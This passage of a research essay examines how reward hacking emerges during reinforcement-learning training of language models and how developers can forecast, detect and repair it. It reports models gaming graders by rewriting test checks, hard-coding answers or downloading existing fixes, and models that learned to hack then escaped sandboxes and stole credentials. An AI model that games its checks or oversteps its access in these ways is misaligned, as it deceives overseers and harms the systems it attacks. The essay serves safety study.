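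*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports the same pattern for 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after RL. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 samples. This was an easy test because the starting model already got 23.5% of single attempts right. The paper also reports that longer training can produce modest improvements in reasoning.

This evidence is reassuring for a forecaster with thousands of samples per question, but much less so for one with a thousand in total. It also concerns correct solutions, which models have practised extensively in pretraining and fine-tuning. They have had no such practice with a hack that depends on a quirk of one grader.

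### Estimating the rate of exploits too rare to sample

EleutherAI tried to measure rare exploits without drawing enormous samples. Its method, importance sampling, makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers start the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit and let the model finish the answer. For one problem, the estimated exploit rate is

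p̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ E(xᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

where m is the number of attempts, yᵢ is the opening text and xᵢ is the completed answer. E is 1 if the answer exploits the grader and 0 otherwise. The model itself would write the opening with probability p(yᵢ), while the source of the openings produces it with probability q(yᵢ). Suppose the model would write a certain opening once in a million answers, the source produces it once in a hundred, and it leads to an exploit half the time. Each exploit then counts for only 1/10,000, and this opening adds 0.01 × 0.5 × 1/10,000, or one in two million, to the estimate. That is exactly how often the model would write the opening and then exploit the grader.

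Good openings have to lead to exploits and be text the model might plausibly have written. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, on exploits with no reasoning before them. When the researchers let this "donor" reason before answering, it still exploited the grader in about 34% of cases, and it usually mentioned the exploit in its reasoning. They used the first words of that reasoning as openings. Because fine-tuning had not directly trained the donor's reasoning, that reasoning still resembled the original model's.

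Five-word openings from the GPT-OSS donor had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the model, or about one in seven million, and led to exploits 4.1% of the time. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged −28.8 and led to exploits 0.5% of the time. Openings from a donor based on a Qwen model led to exploits almost as often as those from the GPT-OSS donor, but had a much lower average log-probability of −44.5.

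The researchers tested the estimates on a GPT-OSS model as it learned to exploit graders, comparing them with rates measured by ordinary sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploits per million answers | Measured exploits per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 25 | 310 | 11,000 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 228 | 1,100,000 | 610,000 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is imprecise because it rests on about two exploits in about 10,000 answers, but that can't explain a factor of 100,000. The formula is correct on average if the openings cover every route to an exploit. The donor rarely produced the openings that most often led the model to an exploit, so the estimate missed most of the total. A few exploits with very large weights can also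 make the estimate too high, which is why the last row exceeds a million per million.

An estimate this far off can't show that a run is safe, but its trend was more useful. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether each type of exploit would appear in more than 10% of answers later in training. Ranking the types by slope put every type that passed 10% above every type that did not, for a perfect score of 1.00, where guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.82 with openings from the Qwen donor and 0.52 with openings from Claude.

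EleutherAI considers this test too easy. It trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of exploits, which gives a much smoother learning curve than RL. Of the ten cases in which an exploit did not emerge, only two came from the exploit-trained model. The other eight came from control training that contained no exploits, so the test mostly measured whether the method could distinguish a model learning to exploit graders from one learning something else. A developer faces the harder problem of predicting which exploits will emerge from a single RL run, including types that nobody has thought to monitor. The method also needs checkpoints from the run, so even a perfect version could give a warning early in training but not before it starts.

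### Accidental exploits and deliberate ones

The estimates failed because the donor's openings, which talk about exploiting the grader from the start, could not reproduce most early exploits. In those, the model reasoned about the problem in an ordinary way and seemed to fool the grader by accident. EleutherAI searched the reasoning before successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such word in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44.

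If the exploits searched were typical, multiplying these shares by the measured rates roughly shows how much each kind grew. Exploits without such words rose about fourfold between the two checkpoints, from 0.3% to 1.1% of answers. Exploits with them rose more than thirtyfold, from less than 0.2% to 5.5%. The kind that was less common at checkpoint 15 came to dominate. A word search can miss plans worded differently, and the fine-tuning examples may have encouraged the deliberate form, so these figures don't show that RL would do the same.

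However, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report similar evidence from RL in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming problems with incomplete tests that had three loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that compares as equal to anything. At step 40, the model's reasoning presented this trick as a legitimate solution. By step 140, the model wrote that its program did not sort the list as required, and submitted it because it would pass the tests.

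The researchers also showed the model a fixed set of hacks at different points in training. Its reasoning treated 82% of them as correct solutions at step 40 but only 14% at step 200, while the share it described as incorrect rose from 11% to 74%. Since the code was the same each time, the change was in how the model interpreted the hacks.

A forecaster who searches base-model samples for an intention to cheat could therefore miss the hack that training later teaches. Sorting answers by whether the code passes the planned grader but fails a stricter one is safer. Even then, the forecaster may measure the base rate and payoff of a different strategy from the one that wins. In Deng and colleagues' runs, those figures would have described faulty programs, which lost to rare hard-coding.

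### Strategies built from parts during training

RL may be able to teach a model some strategies that are almost absent from base-model samples, because training can make their parts more common for other reasons. Suppose that, to rewrite the tests, a model has to read the test file, edit a file other than its own solution, and remove the checks in that edit. If each step occurs independently in 3% of base-model answers, the full hack occurs in 0.0027% of them, and 50,000 samples would contain about one. The first two steps can also help a model solve the task honestly, since it may need to see what the tests expect or fix a fault elsewhere in the project. If training raises each of those two steps to 50% for that reason, the hack's rate rises to 0.75%, almost 280 times its base rate, before any hack has earned a reward.

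Controlled experiments show that RL can teach models to combine parts they already know. Qu describes one by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught models two functions separately without showing them the combination. The models then learned to combine the functions through RL. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After RL, models solved problems with more numbers than in training and used tree shapes they had not trained on. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided shapes. The order in which a model learns combinations therefore depends on their structure as well as their parts.

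Krishnamurthy and colleagues appear to disagree, since they saw no new reasoning patterns emerge in their arithmetic experiments. They found that RL helps models chain more steps together, but they count this as getting better at an existing strategy, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as new. For a forecaster, a new combination matters if it earns reward in a different way from its parts, as test-rewriting does. How far RL can go beyond combining existing skills is an open question, according to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026).

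Beigi and colleagues tracked three abilities that may be parts of a hack. At each checkpoint, they asked the model whether the code in a fixed set of solutions was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what flaw in the tests it could exploit. Two other language models scored the replies. The model passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting what the tests would accept at step 47, and for explaining an exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as hacks in at least 25% of answers in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

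These skills predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did. The researchers scored each checkpoint by the share of fixed hacks on which the model showed all three skills. Among checkpoints where the model hacked less than 5% of the time, those with a high score reached a hacking rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. Even checkpoints already hacking 15% to 30% of the time reached only 25% if their score was low. Removing the internal activity patterns associated with the three skills cut hacking by 26 percentage points and barely changed ordinary coding accuracy. This suggests that the skills contribute to hacking and don't merely develop alongside it.

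In the same study, the researchers switched to a grader without the loopholes at step 180, when the model was hacking in about 40% of answers. Hacking fell to 3%, but the skill score stayed at about 0.73. When they switched back 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The higher starting rate probably explains part of the difference. Still, a developer who starts a new RL stage from such a model would find few hacks in its samples and could badly overestimate how long hacking would take to spread.

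The score has limits as a forecasting method. It comes from one kind of coding environment with three known loopholes. The researchers chose the warning level of 0.35 to describe runs they had already seen, in which the score passed that level about 40 steps before sustained hacking. The skills also developed during the run, so a test before training would have found them weak. Such a test could be most useful for models that have already been through RL.

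### Hacks planted by earlier fine-tuning

Developers can also supply a missing strategy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and applies RL. The method raised the chance of solving a problem both in one attempt and within 256. This is the clearest recent exception to the finding that RL doesn't enable a model to solve problems its base model couldn't, but the new solutions came partly from the teacher.

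A teacher model can pass on hacks in the same way. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks the answer in another, and let them edit both. They first trained eight models with RL directly, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the check. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, passed by cheating, which o4-mini occasionally did when it couldn't solve a puzzle.

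After this fine-tuning, the models still hacked close to 0% of the time, but several began hacking within 100 steps of RL, and Qwen2.5-7B ended at 96%. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked during RL, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout RL and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without cheating.

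The share of cheating examples seems to have mattered more than their number. In a separate comparison with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, 100 of them (5%) cheating, Llama 3.2 3B went on to hack about 80% of the time. The larger dataset contained almost twice as many cheating examples, but they made up only 1.2% of it, and the same model hacked less than 20% of the time. This is only suggestive, because the amount of fine-tuning also differed between the two experiments. Within the smaller dataset, where only the share of cheating examples varied, a higher share led to earlier hacking.

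Fine-tuning may also determine which hack wins. Qwen2.5-7B, which was fine-tuned on the cheating examples, almost always rewrote the checking code so that anything passed. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through RL alone, always changed the target number to one it could reach. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not fully explain the different hacks.

A forecaster might have found these hacks in samples even though the training curves start near zero. If a fine-tuned model cheated as often as its fine-tuning examples did, 1,000 samples would contain about twelve cheating answers. If it cheated a tenth as often, the chance of at least one would still be about 70%. Checking the fine-tuning data is more reliable than sampling, because it shows the form of the hack even if none of the samples contain it.

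## What a collapsed model shows and hides from its overseers

Overseers can sample the trained model itself, and entropy collapse makes those samples easier to summarize. If 95% of a model's answers use one strategy, that strategy will make up a majority of five samples 99.9% of the time. The base model in the coding example is harder to describe from so few samples. Only 10% of its answers are honest solutions, so five samples would include none of them 59% of the time.

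A hack that has spread through a task can also show up in the scores alone. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of AI agents with RL, describes a task in which agents wrote an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, three-quarters of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts received exactly that score. Honest interpreters would rarely tie to two decimal places, so an auditor can spot such a cluster without reading any code. Test-rewriting can't be detected this way because it earns the same full mark as a correct solution, but once it dominates, anyone who reads a handful of answers will find it.

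Collapse therefore helps overseers who want to know what a model usually does on its training tasks. It is less helpful, and sometimes harmful, when they want to know what else the model can do or how it will behave on other tasks.

### Solutions that training hides

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) measures what disappears from a model's samples using Countdown, a puzzle whose solutions a program can list completely. The model gets three or four numbers and must combine all of them to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, it can reach 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Zhou and Li group solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation, so both of these have the opening "4 ×". The average puzzle has about 2.5 openings that can lead to a solution.

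Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and also tested published checkpoints from someone else's GRPO run on a similar model. At each checkpoint, they sampled 320 answers per puzzle and measured coverage, the share of all possible solutions that appeared at least once.

| Run and training step | Single attempts that were correct | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 9.7% |
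| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

Coverage fell by 67% in the PPO run after step 50 and by 43% in the GRPO run, while accuracy rose several-fold in both. On the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both steps, coverage fell from 56% to 29%, so the drop did not come only from hard puzzles that the model no longer attempted.

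The fall in the PPO run starts from step 50 rather than from the base model, which rarely wrote answers in the required format. During training, more solutions first appeared in the model's samples, and then most of them stopped appearing. Samples taken before the run would have been a poor guide to what the model could do at step 50.

Zhou and Li then looked for the point in an answer where the alternatives disappear. They took valid solutions written by a program and measured how likely early and late checkpoints were to produce them. In the PPO run, the log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token before the first arithmetic operator and by 0.28 from there on, a ratio of 16. In the GRPO run, it fell by 8.08 and 0.71, a ratio of 11.

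These ratios exaggerate the contrast over a whole solution, because the opening is only a few tokens long. Under the PPO model, the opening lost 8.5 nats of log-probability in total and the rest of the solution lost 3.1. The opening's loss still makes it about 5,000 times less likely. Part of that loss may reflect wording, since the program's phrasing is not the model's own.

A model that rarely starts a solution may still be able to finish it. To test this, Zhou and Li began the answer with text such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let the model continue. This raised the rate at which the PPO model at step 275 reached a valid solution with the chosen opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. The late GRPO model improved less, from 10.4% to 18.8%. Luck explains part of the success, because about 7% of possible continuations from a given opening reach the target. On the harder puzzles with four numbers, the PPO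 model succeeded only 4.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% by luck.

At step 50, the same supplied openings had led to a valid solution only 11.3% of the time. The model had become better at finishing these solutions while starting them less and less often on its own. A strategy can therefore become more likely to succeed when used, even while the model uses it less.

How much a run hides depends on the training recipe. Zhou and Li also compared published models on six mathematics tests. RL applied directly to Qwen2.5 base models cut the entropy of the first calculation by 30% at 7 billion parameters and by 41% at 14 billion. On one word problem, the smaller model worked backwards from the final total in 10 of its 59 correct answers before RL, and in none of its 64 answers afterwards. OLMo 3, which had fine-tuning and DPO before RL, kept nearly all of its entropy (1.19 nats after fine-tuning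 and 1.14 after RL), though the two model families differ in many other ways.

### Sampling for dormant strategies

A strategy that is missing from a trained model's samples may therefore be dormant, meaning the model can still carry it out but almost never starts it. More sampling can reveal such a strategy, but if the model uses it in 0.01% of its answers, an overseer needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Across a million similar prompts, the model would use it about 100 times.

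In the PPO run, 337 openings were missing from the late model's first 512 answers to a puzzle, and 336 of them were also missing from the next 512. Small changes to the context revealed more than further sampling. On 33 puzzles that the model had solved at step 50, the late model found no solution in 2,048 attempts per puzzle. When Zhou and Li had it continue from one of its own failed attempts, it found a solution 12% of the time, and a workable opening raised this to 23%.

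Supplying openings works only for strategies that the overseer can name. A program can list every opening in Countdown, but nobody can list every way to cheat on a coding task. Earlier samples provide a partial list. On two mathematics tests, Zhou and Li collected first calculations that the base model had used but the RL-trained model no longer did. When given these calculations, the trained model reached a correct answer 85% of the time on one test and 71% on the other. A developer could test for a hack the same way, by starting the answer with the command that opens the test file. Samples collected for a forecast are therefore still useful even if the forecast was wrong, because they suggest which strategies to try on the finished model.

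Saved checkpoints are another source. Zhou and Li compared several ways of recovering lost solutions, with 64 samples per puzzle.

| Method | Coverage | Single attempts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Final model, no change | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| Asking for a different method | 12.5% | 28.2% |
| More random sampling (temperature 1.0) | 12.7% | 26.4% |
| Blending weights from step 50 into late layers | 15.2% | 30.5% |
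| Drawing half the samples from step 50 | 21.1% | 16.1% |

Asking the model for another method barely helped, so an overseer shouldn't treat a model's failure to offer alternatives as evidence that it has none. Blending in earlier weights raised coverage by 37% without reducing accuracy, which is useful for building a better model. An auditor who only wants to see the alternatives can ignore accuracy and sample the earlier checkpoint directly.

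Some dormant strategies recover much better than others. Zhou and Li found 28 openings that the model had used at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 answers at step 275. When the model was given these openings, it reached a valid solution 53% of the time. With a broader set of 276 openings that the late model never used on other puzzles, it did so only 9% of the time. A strategy that was common before it disappeared is therefore a better candidate for testing than one that was always rare.

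These tests measure how well a model completes a strategy, not how often it would start one. If a model starts to edit the tests in one of every 20,000 answers and completes the hack half of those times, it hacks in one of every 40,000. The completion rate still matters, because a new prompt or more training could make the model start the hack more often. For example, hacking returned quickly when Beigi and colleagues restored a loophole they had closed.

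### Motives that the reward cannot separate

Overseers may also want to know why a model behaves as it does. A model that solves coding tasks to help the user and one that solves them to get a high score could act differently on tasks without a grader. Geodesic extended its toy model to include motives, which it calls cognitive patterns. The policy first picks a motive, which then determines the probability of each action. On any task, an ineffective motive usually fails and an aligned motive usually succeeds. A misaligned motive matches the aligned one on training tasks but not on others.

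The reward depends only on the action a, so the payoff of motive c on the training tasks is

r(c) = Σₐ P(a | c) · r(a)

On the training tasks, each action has the same probability under the aligned motive as under the misaligned one, so the two motives have equal payoffs. As with any two equally rewarded strategies, training widens the lead of whichever starts out more common. Geodesic ran the exact updates from three starting points with the same success rate but different mixes of the two motives. Success on the training tasks rose in the same way in all three runs, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive than the misaligned one also did well on other tasks.

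A small difference in the starting mix can determine which motive dominates. In the earlier example of two equally rewarded strategies, a starting lead of 6% to 5% grew to more than four to one. Whether the motive with that lead was aligned or misaligned, it would come to dominate by the same margin, and the training curve would be exactly the same.

A forecaster could correctly predict that the model will learn to solve its tasks without cheating, whichever of the two motives it has. No number of samples from the training prompts would show which one it has, because both motives produce the same answers there. Samples from other prompts could, if the forecaster knew which prompts bring out the difference. Collapse makes the results easier to interpret, since one motive accounts for most answers, but it also makes the other motive harder to detect.

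Barzdukas and colleagues produced the same pattern in a real model with Alice and Bob, but they had planted both characters. Exactly equal payoffs may also be uncommon. Geodesic suggests that a model that only pretends to cooperate might sometimes defect during training, which would let a sincere motive overtake the insincere one even if it started with a much smaller share. A motive to score well could instead gain an advantage over a sincere one if it leads the model to exploit loopholes that a helpful model would leave alone.

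Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a test that can separate some of these motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They fine-tune one copy of a model on invented documents implying that graders reward a certain coding style while the developer prefers the alternative, and a second copy on documents that reverse these preferences. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. If the first copy uses it in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points toward the grader's preference.

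The gap tended to grow between early and late checkpoints of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. In a separate check on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 points for a version trained to hack rewards. A forecaster could run this test on the starting model, but the growth during RL suggests that a single early measurement would soon be out of date. That growth was measured at several checkpoints of one run.

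### Choosing recipes and repairing environments

To help developers choose between training recipes, a forecast only has to rank them correctly. Base-model samples alone can't rank them, so Deng and colleagues also needed reference runs to choose prompt orders that delay hacking. Collapse gives little help with the forecast itself, because recipes differ partly in how quickly they cause it. But it makes finished runs easy to classify, so a developer who can do several small runs per recipe can count how many end in hacking.

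The recipe may also change during the run. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the developers adjusted the clipping limits whenever entropy got too low or too high. A forecaster who knew only the starting settings could not have known which limits the run would use later, and would have had to model the rule for adjusting them.

To repair an environment (a task with its files, tools and grader), a developer needs a list of exploits that work. How often the model uses each exploit matters less, because the developer has reason to close a loophole whether the model uses it 1% or 0.01% of the time. Such loopholes are common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit that found 323 hackable tasks among 1,968, or about one in six.

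Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how the company checks its RL environments. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and in April it froze changes to them for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and it reinstated those environments only after repair.

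Before training, Xiaomi used a dedicated AI agent to search for exploits. The agent found many that the company had not seen in earlier training, and each round of repairs exposed more, until the agent could no longer find one that worked. The developers still audited answers during the run, because the model might discover shortcuts that the agent had missed, and they gave confirmed hacks zero reward. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of answers throughout the run, but this figure excludes any hacks that the checks missed.

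Other developers describe a similar mix of preparation and auditing. In early experiments, the models in *Maco-RL* (2026) copied existing fixes from version histories and leftover build files, and the developers then removed those files. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports that its developers blocked attempts to retrieve existing solutions while the model worked and excluded confirmed hacks from training.

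Collapse makes repair harder because one successful exploit can hide the next. *Avalon-M1* describes tasks in which agents had to fix bugs in public software, where the version history contained the published fix. After the developers removed that history, one audit found that in 24 of 66 attempts the agent downloaded the project or the fix from the internet instead. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, and the rest averaged 0.05. A forecaster should therefore make a new forecast after each repair. If the repair changes the grader, rescoring the old base-model samples may be enough, but if it blocks an action partway through a task, the forecaster needs new samples to see what the model does instead.

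Some exploits may be too elaborate to appear in base-model samples. In another *Avalon-M1* task, agents had to write a C compiler, and the grader used altered copies of the test programs to catch memorized answers. One agent built a table of expected outputs that ignored variable names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered programs. This agent scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. *Avalon-M1* calls the policy "the most thorough auditor" because many types of problem were first found in training rollouts, not in code review.

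### Deciding what to look for

A forecast can be less precise for monitoring than for repair. The eventual hack only has to be on the list of things that auditors check, even if the forecast ranks it third. Collapse helps auditors because a winning hack soon becomes common enough to find. The *Avalon-M1* developers searched their logs every one to three days for known signs of hacking, such as attempts to read the grader's files. They also reconstructed and inspected the work from the three best attempts in each environment, which can reveal a hack that nobody has identified yet. A sudden rise in reward variance, as in Prime Intellect's experiments, can also prompt a closer look.

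A forecast can correctly predict the main strategy and still miss an unexpected behavior. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. The model was also adding too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments. A forecaster who had sorted base-model answers into honest solutions and ones that rewrote the tests would probably have counted code with notes to a reviewer as honest.

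Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A forecast of how quickly a flagged exploit would spread could help reviewers decide which flags to investigate first, but only if the forecast is more reliable than the flags.

### Judging a finished model

A forecast made from training prompts is least useful for deciding whether a finished model is safe to release. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 Anthropic environments that they knew were hackable. The model learned to hack them, as a forecaster would expect. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key.

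The model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader, so an overseer who ran only those would have missed the problem. Sampling the starting checkpoint in the security simulations would not have revealed it either, because that checkpoint never carried out an unauthorized attack. Training changed the model's behaviour on tasks far from those it had practised, which neither base rates nor payoffs on the training prompts measure.

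Not every dangerous behavior grows because training rewards it. Anthropic assessed four real incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, and it identified a tendency in the models to explain away evidence that those systems were real. The company found examples of this reasoning in its RL runs, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, so a forecast of what training will reinforce would have missed the problem. Anthropic's pre-release audits also did not reveal misbehavior this severe, partly because the company had never tested models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added tests for these behaviors, and it considers designing evaluations that represent real use an open research problem.
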